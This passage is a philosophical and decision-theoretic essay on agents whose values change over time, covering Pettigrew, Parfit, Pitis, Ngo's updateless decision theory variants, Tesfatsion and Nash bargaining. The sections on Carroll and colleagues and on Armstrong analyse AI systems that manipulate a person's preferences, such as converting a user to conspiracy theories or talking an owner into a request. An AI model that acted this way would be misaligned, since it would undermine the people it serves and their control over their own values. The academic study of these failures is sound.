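$$U_t = OU_t + \sum_i ESU_{t_i} + \sum_i MSU_{t_i}$$

*OU* covers what the agent takes to be objectively right or wrong. Only the agent's present judgement counts here, so your future views on immigration don't. *ESU* covers things like friendship, which people value even when nothing is happening, and it counts at every moment from now on. The sooner a friendship comes to matter more to you than the dream job abroad, the more moments count in its favour. *MSU* covers pleasures that people value only while they are having them, so in practice the self that goes to the water park decides whether the ticket is worth buying. This rule matches most people's reactions to all three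 cases, but it requires the agent to know which kind of value is involved. Two selves might disagree about that too, for example if one regards eating meat as a matter of taste and the other regards it as wrong.

### Putting two selves on one scale

The threshold of 5/11 takes both sets of numbers at face value, although, as Witsenhausen pointed out, their units are arbitrary. If we double the later utilities to 6 for A and 16 for B, then

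$$V(A) = 10w + 6(1-w) = 6 + 4w$$
$$V(B) = 4w + 16(1-w) = 16 - 12w$$

and A wins only when *w* is above 5/8. With equal weights, B now wins by 10 to 8.

We can't tell from an agent's choices between gambles how the units of two selves' utility scales compare. If a self is indifferent between getting some outcome for sure and having a 70% chance of its best outcome and a 30% chance of its worst, that outcome lies 70% of the way up its scale. But whoever measures the utilities has to pick the numbers at the top and bottom of the scale. The "zero-one rule" sets every self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Pettigrew rejects this rule with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrifying tortures. Each new horror becomes his worst outcome and raises the utility of the outcomes above it, including lemon ice cream, although he doesn't like ice cream any more than before.

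The same thing would distort the A/B agent's decision, because the later self could lose much of its influence just by thinking of a worse outcome. Suppose each self's best outcome is its favourite of A and B, and both selves put the worst outcome at 0 on their original scales. After rescaling, the earlier self prefers A by 0.6 and the later self prefers B by 0.625, so A wins when *w* is above about 51%. If the later self then thinks of a disaster that it would put at −12 on its original scale, its rescaled preference for B shrinks to 5/20, or 0.25, and A wins when *w* is above about 29%.

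Harsanyi suggested using empathy to put two people's utilities on a single scale. You ask yourself whether you would rather be one person with one outcome or the other person with another. This may be hard even when the other person is your own future self. Pettigrew doubts that someone without children can judge whether it would be worse to lose their job now or to be their future parent-self and see their child lose a job. L. A. Paul argues that people can't empathise in this way with their future selves across a transformative experience.

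An outcome can change in value even if the agent's taste for it stays the same, which makes it hard to find two things that she values equally before and after the change. Pettigrew considers Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer, and who would come to value conformity more if she joined the police. He argues that the outcome "Aneri eats chocolate ice cream" would change in value even if she liked chocolate ice cream as much as ever. At present, she is unsure which job would go with the ice cream. As a police officer, she would be certain that it goes with police work, which she would by then like slightly better than she now likes conservation. However, the *difference* in value between chocolate and vanilla can stay constant when everything else is equal.

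If the agent can find a difference like that, it has a common unit. Suppose having chocolate instead of vanilla adds half a unit on the earlier self's scale and a quarter of a unit on the later self's. If the agent has good reason to think both selves care equally about the flavour, it should double the later utilities, and 5/8 is the right threshold. This still relies on a judgement that the preference is equally strong at both times, which no pattern of choices can prove.

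For the A/B agent, a common unit is enough. Adding a constant to all of one self's utilities shifts A and B equally, so the zero point doesn't affect the comparison. The zero point does matter when the options lead to different numbers of selves or give them different weights. Schwarz shows this for an agent that adds up the utility of each stage of its life. A long life with eleven stages worth 1 each beats a short one with a single stage worth 10. After subtracting 2 from every stage, the long life scores −11 and the short one scores 8.

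Averaging the stages removes the dependence on the zero point, but it gives odd results. It ranks a long life at −10 per stage above a single stage at −11. If a life has had six stages at 10, it also ranks adding one miserable stage at −5 above adding three tolerable ones at 3, because the average falls to about 7.9 instead of 7.7. Schwarz concludes that an agent should assign utility to the whole sequence rather than build it up from the stages. Each of Pettigrew's selves already has a utility for the entire outcome, but an agent following his formula still needs a common zero point if its choice affects how much weight each self gets.

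### Whether past values still count

By time 1, the earlier utilities are in the past, and it is less obvious that they should have any weight. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known case. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to, and in middle age he does ask her.

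She should refuse if the young man's utilities rank the options and agree if the older man's do. Parfit thought she might regard her promise as made to the young man, so that the older man cannot release her from it. This gives her a reason to keep the promise, but it doesn't show that the husband himself has a reason to give up his land. Pettigrew's Fernando faces a milder version of the problem, without the promise. He can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities, knowing he will later prefer to give the money to his children.

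Other cases suggest that past desires don't count. Parfit says that when he was young he strongly wanted to be a poet, and that this desire didn't depend on his continuing to have it. He no longer wants to write poems, and he can't see that the old desire gives him any reason to. A six-year-old may want to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, but it would be strange if the man of fifty had to ride it because he once wanted to. If past desires did count, people would also have to keep track of how long they had held each one.

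Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, explains why past values usually don't count but sometimes do. He is writing about what is good for people with dementia, which isn't quite the same question as which utilities an agent should act on. In his view, to value something is to judge it worthwhile, and people revise their judgements over time. If we weigh someone's old values alongside their new ones, we fail to treat the new ones as a change of mind. This explanation requires only that the person can still understand what they used to value and why, so that it makes sense to ask them why they gave it up. It doesn't assume that later values are wiser.

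Someone with dementia may no longer be able to answer that question. Franklin-Hall imagines Ms. Bell, who wanted to keep the family heirlooms in the family but now happily gives them away to neighbours. In his view, if she can no longer understand her old commitment, she hasn't revised it, and it still has some bearing on what is good for her. Her present pleasure in giving counts too. He contrasts this with the view that past values matter only after a person has stopped caring about anything. On that view, if Ms. Bell loses interest in the heirlooms at 85 and stops caring about anything at 88, keeping them in the family stops being good for her at 85 and becomes good for her again at 88.

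The middle-aged nobleman can presumably still explain what attracted him to socialism and why he abandoned it, so on Franklin-Hall's test his old ideals don't bear on what is good for him now. The test would give the A/B agent's earlier utilities no weight at time 1 if the agent had reached the new ones by reasoning, but some weight if damage had caused the change and left the agent unable to understand the old ones. The numbers alone aren't enough to apply the test, because they change from 10 and 4 to 3 and 8 in both cases.

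In Open for Debate, Pettigrew describes a debt to past selves that depends instead on what the past self gave up. The nobleman inherited his estates, so his younger self sacrificed nothing to get them and the older man owes him little for them. If the A/B agent's earlier self had paid to prepare for A, the payment would be a sacrifice, but it would be of little use to a later self that wants B.

### Letting old preferences fade

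An agent may also have several objectives that discount the future at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with the Procrastinator's Peril, in which an agent either works or plays each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3, but its value falls by only 10% with each day of delay. The agent adds the two objectives together.

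| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent repeats the calculation, gets the same answer and plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table. Each objective on its own discounts at a constant rate, so the inconsistency comes entirely from combining them.

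Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He assumes that each objective satisfies the axioms of expected utility and is dynamically consistent. He then requires the same of the combination, and adds that if every objective is indifferent between two prospects, the combination must be indifferent too. A theorem of Harsanyi's says that the combined value must then be a sum with fixed weights. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the values of some future course of events under two objectives, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Seen from one step earlier, that future is worth

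$$w_1\gamma_1 V_1 + w_2\gamma_2 V_2$$

but when it arrives, it is worth

$$w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2$$

The two formulas can rank all futures the same way only if $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2$, so no fixed weights will work for objectives that discount at different rates.

Multiplying each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step solves this problem by making the weights depend on history. After the first day, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Another day of play then counts for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work for 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works, as it planned. The rewards on the second day differ from those on the first even though the agent's situation is otherwise the same. The title calls these rewards "non-Markovian" because they depend on what has already happened as well as on the present state. The agent only needs to remember one extra number for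 each objective.

This restores dynamic consistency by giving the first self control of everything that follows. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship. He thinks it is a strong argument against using dynamic consistency to settle the distant future, because preferences change and people shouldn't be stuck with their ancestors' preferences. He proposes two compromises. One is N-step commitment, in which the current self controls the next *N* steps, and then the weights return to their starting values. The procrastinator then plays once every *N* days and works in between.

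The other compromise, historical discounting, has no sudden resets. After each step, the agent updates the weight $y_i$ on objective *i* to

$$\eta\, y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma} + (1-\eta)\, w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight that the present self would start with, $\gamma_\Sigma$ is the discount factor of the combination, and η is a number between 0 and 1. This is a moving average of past preferences in which older ones gradually count for less. At η = 1, the first self keeps control forever, and at η = 0, each self starts afresh. Suppose η is 0.95 and $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 0.9. After one day, the weight on play is 0.95 × 0.5/0.9 + 0.05, or about 0.58, while the weight on work stays at 1. A day of play then counts for 0.29 against 0.3 for work, so the agent works, and it keeps working because the weight on play continues to fall.

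Pitis also tries a version in which the agent's preferences actually change. Over the first ten steps, it shifts from preferring play to preferring occasional play, so that a day off is rewarding only after a long enough stretch without one.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
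| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the first self loses 0.002, and the later selves eventually get to live by their own preferences. The loss is small because the first self cares so little about what happens after 50 steps. The A/B agent's earlier self doesn't discount the choice at time 1, so it would lose the full 6 units if its later self took B. Pitis's method also assumes that the agent can compare utilities across generations. He leaves open how the agent should set $\gamma_\Sigma$, which he calls a normative question.

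### When the choice shapes the values

All of these weighting schemes become harder to defend when the agent can influence which values it will be judged by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for an AI system acting on a person's behalf. In their model, the person's reward function scores each step of what happens and depends on their "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the system can change both the outside world and the person's cognitive state. The person may then score the same event differently before and after the change, so the system's designer has to decide which scores it should maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

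| Objective | How the system evaluates what happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's reward function at that step | Can favour making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Every step by the reward function the person ends up with | Ignores earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial reward | Every step by the reward function the person starts with | Can block later changes of mind |
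| Natural shifts reward | By the reward functions the person would probably have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve on those |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the person's values must develop as they would have without the system | Often leaves nothing for the system to do |
| Myopic reward | By the current reward function, one step ahead | Can still favour influence, and makes the system less capable |
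| Privileged reward | By a single reward function that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every reward function the person could come to have ranks at least as high as inaction, and picks one that can't be improved for one without being worse for another | May allow only inaction |

Their main example is Bob, whom the system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises real-time reward will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

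Using Bob's initial reward function protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". Retraining the system on his current preferences may not help, because if he still believes the theories, he will ask for more of them.

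Maximising the initial reward function can also lead a system to change the person's values. In a case adapted from Parfit's, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial reward will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

Most readers will side with the Bob who hasn't been converted. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. For instance, we could replace the conspiracy theories with exercise that Bob hates until he is fit. With the same scores of −100 and +100, many people would now side with the later Bob. A designer therefore can't tell from the scores which self to trust.

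ParetoUD gives neither self's utilities priority, but it allows Bob the conspiracy theorist and Bob the sceptic only inaction. The A/B agent can also use ParetoUD if we treat the safe option C as inaction. B is then ruled out because the earlier self prefers C. A is allowed only if the later self likes it at least as much as C. Otherwise, C is the only option left.

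## Writing a policy that takes the later utility function as an input

An agent that is unsure how its values will develop could choose a policy that takes its later utility function as an input. Suppose the A/B agent thinks there is only a 50% chance that its utilities for A and B will change from 10 and 4 to 3 and 8. It can consider the flexible policy "take A if my utilities stay the same and B if they change", as well as "take A regardless".

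Witsenhausen had a similar idea for his policy review committee. His "superpolicy" picks the committee's policy at each meeting based on the record of its past opinions and any outside evidence about where opinion is heading. Such rules are easy to write down and give an agent more policies to choose from, but the agent still needs a standard to rank them by. By the A/B agent's earlier utilities, the flexible policy is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and taking A regardless is worth 10. If the agent scores each outcome by the utilities it will have at the time, the flexible policy is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, and taking A regardless is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5.

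### From earlier beliefs to earlier values

The AI researcher Richard Ngo reached the same problem from updateless decision theory. He starts with UDT2, a variant for agents that have limited time to think. It starts from later beliefs than UDT 1.1 does and searches less thoroughly. As Ngo describes it, an agent with beliefs Y and utility function U does three things:

1. It returns to some earlier set of beliefs, X.
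2. It spends a short time looking for the policy P with the highest expected U, according to X.
3. It applies that policy to its present beliefs and takes the action P(Y).

The agent sets aside what it has learned while it looks for a policy, but it keeps its present utility function. The A/B agent would therefore still take B at time 1, as it would if it reran UDT 1.1. Ngo finds this suspicious. He asks how an agent is meant to know what it cares about if it has set aside so much of what it has learned that it doesn't know who or where it is.

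Ngo's first fix is to hide the present utility function from the search. The agent at X picks a policy P(Y, U), which takes both the later beliefs and the later utility function as inputs. It looks for a policy that does well by the utility functions it expects to have across many future situations. But it then has to combine the utilities of what are effectively different agents, and Ngo notes that there is no canonical way to do this.

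He therefore adds a value-learning rule V, which takes the beliefs Y and returns a utility function. V might be "keep my old values unless I have heard a good argument against them". It must also put the utility functions it returns on a common scale, so that the agent at X can compare them. The agent then looks for the pair of rules that maximises

$$E_X\left[\,V(Y)\big(\text{the outcome of } P(Y)\big)\right]$$

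Ngo withdrew this version, saying only that it doesn't work. One likely reason is that an agent free to choose any V can choose one that is very easy to satisfy. A V that assigns a utility of one million to every outcome will score higher than one that assigns 10 to A and 4 to B, whatever the agent does. The agent needs some other standard for choosing V.

In Ngo's final version, that standard is the agent's earlier preferences, U′. The agent goes back to both X and U′ and chooses the P and V that are best by U′. Ngo specifies that U′ includes preferences about how the agent's values should evolve, and the proposal would achieve little without them. If the A/B agent's earlier self cares only about getting A or B, it will choose a V that always returns 10 and 4, which gives the same result as always using the earlier utilities.

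Now suppose the earlier self also wants its later self to act on any new values it reaches through careful thought, and values this at 7 units. Taking B after careful thought is then worth 4 + 7 = 11 to the earlier self, more than the 10 it gets from A. Taking B after a head injury has changed its values is still worth only 4. The best V returns the new utilities in the first case and the old ones in the second, and the best P takes B in the first and A in the second. A later self that takes B after careful thought is therefore still following the plan.

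This result depends on the earlier self valuing careful thought at 7. If it had chosen 5, B would be worth 9 and the later self would have to take A, however well it had reasoned. The later self might think 5 was far too low, but its opinion counts only if U′ gives that opinion weight. Ngo's final version therefore still ranks plans by the earlier utilities, although it lets an open-minded earlier self plan for a change of mind.

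Ngo admits it seems strange for an earlier agent to tell a later one to change its utility function. He doubts this is any stranger than telling it to change its policy, since the later agent got its values from some process anyway. He also thinks this change to UDT makes it more like an ethical theory, and that P and V would probably be inseparable in practice. But he isn't convinced the result is useful. He says the exercise mainly made him suspicious of the idea of going back to an agent that hasn't updated and letting it make commitments.

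His original worry also applies to U′. An agent's utility function summarises the preferences it shows over many choices in many situations. If the agent goes back to a time before it had made any choices, U′ may give it very little basis for judging P and V. If it goes back less far, its values will be more developed, but it may already know things, such as how Omega's coin landed, that would stop it from making the best plan.

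### The paperclip and lollipop case

One of Ngo's readers objected that an agent with uncertain values would keep giving up what it wants in the actual world, because the same resources could have produced much more value in a possible world where it cares about things that are easy to get. Ngo thought this was acceptable and gave an example with two worlds. In world L, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and in world P it's the other way round.

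Suppose one unit of resources makes 10 lollipops or 1 paperclip in world L, and 10 paperclips or 1 lollipop in world P. Each world has a probability of 0.5. A paperclip maximiser and a lollipop maximiser hold one unit each. Before either knows which world they are in, they can agree to give both units to whichever of them wants the good that is easier to make in that world.

| | Paperclips in L | Paperclips in P | Expected paperclips |
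|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| They make the deal | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The lollipop maximiser's figures are the same with the worlds swapped, so both expect to gain. Suppose they turn out to be in L, and the lollipop maximiser asks for the paperclip maximiser's unit. The paperclip maximiser loses a paperclip and gets nothing back, much as the agent in counterfactual mugging loses $10 after the coin lands heads. Ngo says UDT recommends paying. Before the paperclip maximiser knows which world it is in, a policy of giving is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 extra paperclips, provided the lollipop maximiser would give in P only if the paperclip maximiser would give in L.

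The gain depends on the prior, as the same reader pointed out. If P has probability *p*, the paperclip maximiser expects 1 + 9*p* paperclips acting alone and 20*p* under the deal, so it gains when *p* is above 1/11, while the lollipop maximiser gains when *p* is below 10/11. A paperclip maximiser that had always been 95% sure of L would have no reason to agree.

Neither maximiser's values change in this example, and each can judge the deal by counting only its own good. Now suppose a single agent, whose values may change, could find itself in either world with one unit of resources. It would value paperclips in L and lollipops in P, so in either world it would want the good that is hard to make there. Before it knows which world it is in, it can adopt a policy of making the easy good or of making whichever good it values in that world.

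Let one paperclip count for as much as one lollipop. The agent could count both utility functions in every world, or it could count each one only in the world where it holds it:

$$\sum_{w} P(w)\,\big[u_{\text{clip}}(x_w) + u_{\text{lolly}}(x_w)\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{w} P(w)\, U_w(x_w)$$

Here $x_w$ is what the agent makes in world *w*, and $U_w$ is the utility function it has there.

| Policy | Both utilities count in every world | A utility counts only where the agent holds it |
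|---|---|---|
| Make the easy good | 10 | 0 |
| Make the valued good | 1 | 1 |

The 10 lollipops that the agent makes in L count in full under the first rule, although the agent has no interest in lollipops in L, and count for nothing under the second. The agent's beliefs, resources and possible values are the same in both columns, so the choice of rule determines the result.

Knowing how far its concern extends might help the agent choose a rule. If the agent in L cares about paperclips wherever they might exist, it also cares about the 10 paperclips that the easy policy would make in P. It then values the easy policy at 0.5 × 10 = 5 expected paperclips and the other policy at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The same calculation applies to lollipops for the agent in P, so the deal is as good for the two possible selves as it was for the two maximisers. But if the agent cares about paperclips only because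 it enjoys having them, paperclips made in a world where it would prefer lollipops are no use to it.

Many ordinary tastes are of the second kind. Suppose you have come to love football but live in a town where only the opera is cheap, and that if you had come to love opera instead, you would have lived in a town where only football was cheap. You would hardly spend your evenings at the opera for that reason. The first rule is more attractive for a value such as preventing suffering, which people usually want realised whether or not they are around to care about it.

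The second rule also lets the agent avoid comparing utility scales once it knows which world it is in, because only one utility function applies in each world. But if the agent has to act before it knows, it still has to compare them. Suppose it can buy a tool that will double its output of paperclips in L or one that will double its output of lollipops in P. The first tool adds half a paperclip on average, and the second adds half a lollipop. To choose between them, the agent needs to know how much a paperclip is worth to one self compared with a lollipop to the other.

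Ngo doesn't think an agent should accept every deal of this kind. He says it would be nuts to agree if a pain maximiser pointed out that pain was much easier to create than pleasure in the actual world and asked for all your resources. His critic replied that an agent maximising expected utility has to take such a deal if it assigns enough probability to a world where the deal would have benefited it. The agent could avoid this by never having such beliefs, but that only moves the problem from how it makes decisions to how it forms beliefs.

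A simpler reason to refuse seems to follow from the numbers in the paperclip case. Paperclip maximisers don't mind lollipops, but people who want pleasure also want to avoid pain, so suppose your utility is units of pleasure minus units of pain. If each side acts alone, you get 1 − 10 = −9 in the world where pain is easy to produce and 10 − 1 = 9 in the world where pleasure is. Under the deal, you get −20 and 20. Both average to zero when the worlds are equally likely, so you gain nothing by trading with someone who wants the opposite of what you want.

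### Treating the utility function as an observation

The same critic also argued that UDT doesn't need to change at all. On this view, the agent wants to maximise a quantity U without knowing exactly what U consists of, and dogs and apples matter to it only as ways of getting U. It can treat information about U like any other observation, as if it were a number in the corner of its vision. A change of values would then be like the change in the weather, where one utility function ranked "coast if dry, museum if wet" above the alternatives.

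Ngo answered that no such number exists. An agent has to infer what is valuable from its experiences, and V is the rule it uses to do this. The critic agreed, but thought this meant the proposal contained nothing new, because once V is supplied, UDT can treat its output as an observation and run as before. But V is then fixed from the start, so the agent can only come to value what V already allows. The critic thought this described "completely crystallized rigid values" well, but not values that an agent builds up slowly while its concepts and ways of planning also change. Even a very general V, such as "run a copy of me thinking about ethics", would hide that process instead of explaining it.

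A businessman might survive a plane crash and give the rest of his life to charity. Perhaps he always wanted to live well and the crash taught him that charity was part of living well, in which case he had something like a V all along. Or perhaps he just stopped wanting money. We could still write down a V that turns "I survived a crash" into "I value charity", but it would not have been his rule before the crash, and he might have rejected it if someone had shown it to him.

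Witsenhausen's "hindsight criterion" ranks policies by the opinion that the committee will hold at the end of the planning period. He wrote that to justify treating later values as better information, one would have to think that there is a right thing to do, that the committee knows it only imperfectly, and that its knowledge grows with experience. He called this view optimistic, and thought historians would accept it at best as a slight trend beneath vast fluctuations. For a future with no natural end, he suggested using the opinion expected a limited time ahead, perhaps at the next election. If the committee isn't sure what its final opinion will be, the criterion has to average the utilities of several possible opinions, which requires a common scale.

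Treating values as something to learn also affects how the agent treats the source of its information. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent already has values while it is learning others, and these can affect how willing it is to learn and whether it tries to manipulate the process. Suppose an agent in world L has one unit of resources and will make whichever good its owner asks for. It thinks she is equally likely to ask for lollipops or paperclips, but it could talk her into asking for lollipops.

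If the agent scores itself by whatever she asks for, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 from leaving her alone and 10 from persuading her, so it persuades her. Suppose instead that it wants to make the good she would have asked for without persuasion. If it talks her into lollipops, it makes 10 of them but has only a 50% chance of having made the right thing, so it expects 5. Leaving her alone is still worth 5.5, so it has no reason to interfere. Armstrong reports that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but allows that this design may be too restrictive. The solution works in the example because the agent has settled in advance whose answer counts and under what conditions, which is the rigidity that Ngo's critic complained about.

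Ngo has also described how an agent can be partly rigid. He pictures the agent as a group of subagents that vote on what to do. To make a commitment, the agent stops one subagent from learning but lets it keep its vote. For example, someone who always gets very angry when mistreated is harder to mistreat, even if the anger does them no good on a particular occasion. But the frozen subagent will sometimes vote for stupid things, because it stopped learning before the agent knew of better alternatives.

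Another reader defended the original theory by explaining that it assumed an agent's preferences were unchanging and separate from its knowledge. Going back to an earlier state of belief was meant to preserve the preferences of that state, so a "current" utility function that differed from them was a fault, and an agent that had adopted UDT would ignore it. On this reading, the A/B agent's later self should search with the utilities 10 and 4 and take A.

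Ngo replied that the discussions of UDT he had seen were about undoing changes in belief. He also thought it misleading to imagine an agent having its prior and utility function from the start. The reader accepted that this was a simplifying assumption, and that an agent unsure of its own preferences has an extra problem that the theory wasn't designed to solve. Their disagreement is narrower than it appears, because the agent in Ngo's final version also plans by its earlier preferences, though his U′ can provide for its own replacement.

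### Updating on values and nothing else

An agent might try to update on evidence about what its utility function means, but stay updateless about everything else. Suppose the makers of an AI tell it to maximise the welfare of creatures in "the world I'm from", and other beings give the same instruction to AIs on a distant planet. The AIs' utility functions are worded identically, but the AIs end up wanting different things.

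Before it knows where it is from, such an AI might think it is a million times more likely to be from the distant planet than from Earth. Suppose a policy would bring about a utopia worth 1 on the distant planet, but only if the AI on Earth also follows it and gives up a utopia worth 10 on Earth. The policy has an expected utility of almost 1, compared with about 0.00001 for refusing. A fully updateless AI would therefore adopt the policy and carry it out even after learning that it was from Earth. An AI that updated on which world its instruction referred to would build the utopia on Earth instead.

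But it is hard to say which observations are about values. Suppose a reliable predictor puts $1,000 in one box and $10 in another if it predicts that the agent will take only one of them, and otherwise leaves both empty. The first box is transparent, and the agent sees $1,000 in it. The agent might reason that the world it cares about is evidently one in which both boxes contain money, and take both. An agent that reasons this way will find both boxes empty, because the predictor will have foreseen that it would take both.

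The calculation itself also blurs the line between values and beliefs. It multiplies each world's probability by the utility of what happens there, so doubling a world's probability relative to the others has the same effect on the agent's choices as doubling every utility in that world. Someone watching those choices couldn't tell whether the agent should revise the probability or the utilities.

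### Tesfatsion's rule for updating utilities

An economist proposed a formal rule of the V kind long before this discussion. Tesfatsion (1976), in *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, wanted to help people who have to make the same kind of decision repeatedly and find it easier to judge how good an outcome is than how likely it is. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, combines a prior probability with new evidence. Tesfatsion's rule revises the utility of a policy θ after an event *w* in a similar way:

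$$U(\theta \mid w) \propto u(w \mid \theta) + U(\theta)$$

*U*(θ) is the expected utility that the agent gave policy θ beforehand, and *u*(*w* | θ) is the utility of the event *w* that occurred, given that policy. The agent adds the two for every policy, including those it didn't follow. Next time, it uses the policy with the highest total. It doesn't need to revise its probabilities.

Tesfatsion's example is a trader who orders perishable stock. Suppose each item costs £2 and sells for £3, and demand is equally likely to be 10 or 20. An order of 10 makes £10 either way. An order of 20 loses £10 if demand is 10 and makes £20 if demand is 20, for an average profit of £5. The trader therefore starts by ordering 10. If demand turns out to be 20, the trader adds the profit each order would have made at that demand to its average profit. The totals are 10 + 10 = 20 for the smaller order and 5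 + 20 = 25 for the larger, so the trader orders 20 next time.

The rule allows the utility function to change between periods. Suppose the A/B agent must choose between A and B repeatedly, and its utilities change after the first choice.

| Periods scored with the new utilities | Total for A | Total for B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | A |
| 1 | 13 | 12 | A |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | B |

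The agent keeps its old choice for one more period and then switches. The length of the delay depends on how long it held its old values. If it had scored fifty periods with the old utilities, A would have a lead of 300. The new utilities would reduce that lead by 5 per period, so the agent would keep choosing A for about sixty periods after it came to prefer B.

The timing also depends on the units. If we double the new utilities, the totals after one period are 16 and 20, and the agent switches immediately. Tesfatsion therefore says the agent should score every period's utilities against an origin and unit that it fixes in the first period. This gives the earlier self control of the scale, just as Ngo's final version gives it control of V. But the agent still needs a way to tell, after its values have changed, how large one of its original units is.

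In one special case, the agent wants to pick a number as close as possible to the event, and its utility falls with the square of the distance:

$$u_n(w \mid \theta) = k_n - d_n\,(w-\theta)^2$$

The constants $k_n$ and $d_n$ can depend on what has happened so far, so Tesfatsion remarks that the utilities may reflect fundamental changes in preferences. The best policy is then to choose a weighted average of the agent's initial expectation and the past events, with each event weighted by $d_n$ for its period. Suppose the agent expects 12 and then observes 10 and 20. If $d_n$ is 1 for the first period and 3 for the second, and the initial expectation has the same weight as the first period, the agent's next choice is (12 + 10 + 3 × 20)/5 = 16.4. However, the agent always wants to match the event, and only the strength of that desire changes. The A/B agent's change is more drastic because it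 reverses the order of the options.

Tesfatsion proves that, under certain conditions, the rule eventually does about as well as a full calculation with revised probabilities. The utilities must settle down in the long run, and the revised probabilities must approach the frequencies of the events the agent observes. The proof gives no guarantee for an agent whose values keep changing.

The events must also be independent of the agent's policy. Otherwise, Tesfatsion warns, the agent may switch back and forth between policies forever. Suppose it looks for someone on the left or the right and gets 1 if it finds them, but the other person predicts its choice and always hides on the other side. If it starts with utilities of 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, it looks left and fails, which raises the utility of right to 1.4. It then looks right and fails, which raises the utility of left to 1.6,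 and the cycle continues. The rule therefore can't safely guide an agent when others predict its policy and act on the prediction, as the researcher with the virus does.

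## Choosing the disagreement point in bargaining

A weighted average of two selves' utilities means little unless they are on a common scale. Bargaining theory offers a way to choose a policy without a common scale. A bargaining problem consists of the payoffs two parties could reach by agreement and a disagreement point, the payoffs they would get if bargaining failed. The A/B agent's selves can agree on A, on B, or on a lottery between the two. Suppose that if they don't agree, the earlier self takes the safe option C, which is worth 6 to it and 2 to the later self.

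The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the agreement that maximises

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the parties' payoffs from the agreement and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their payoffs at the disagreement point. A lottery that gives A with probability *p* is worth 4 + 6*p* to the earlier self and 8 − 5*p* to the later one, so the product is (6*p* − 2)(6 − 5*p*). This is largest when *p* is 23/30, or about 77%. The earlier self then expects 8.6 and the later self about 4.2, and both prefer this to C.

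Doubling the later self's utilities doubles the product for every lottery, so the same lottery still has the largest product. The solution also never leaves a party below its disagreement payoff, whereas adding up utilities can. If the agent doubles the later utilities and then weights the selves equally, it picks B, which gives the earlier self 4 instead of the 6 it could have had from C. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, prefers bargaining to adding up rescaled utilities for this reason. He studies agents that are too far apart to communicate but treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents will choose.

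The agent no longer has to choose a weight, but the disagreement point now has as much influence as the weight did.

| If bargaining fails | Disagreement payoffs (earlier, later) | Chance of A under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self takes C | 6, 2 | 77% |
| The earlier self uses the binding device | 9, 2 | 100% |
| The selves toss a fair coin between A and B | 7, 5.5 | 50% |
| The later self takes B | 4, 8 | 0% |

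A party can therefore gain by moving the disagreement point. It can do this by changing its own utility function before bargaining starts, because what it would do without an agreement depends on what it wants.

### Threats and the CoCo value

In Nash's first version of the problem, the disagreement point is given. In 1953, he let each party choose a threat to carry out if they failed to agree. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show how this works when the parties can also pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place.

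| Profits in dollars (first, second) | Second at airport | Second at beach |
|---|---|---|
| First at airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| First at beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement they both go there and make $400 between them. They could make $680 if the second vendor went to the airport, but the first would have to pay the second to go.

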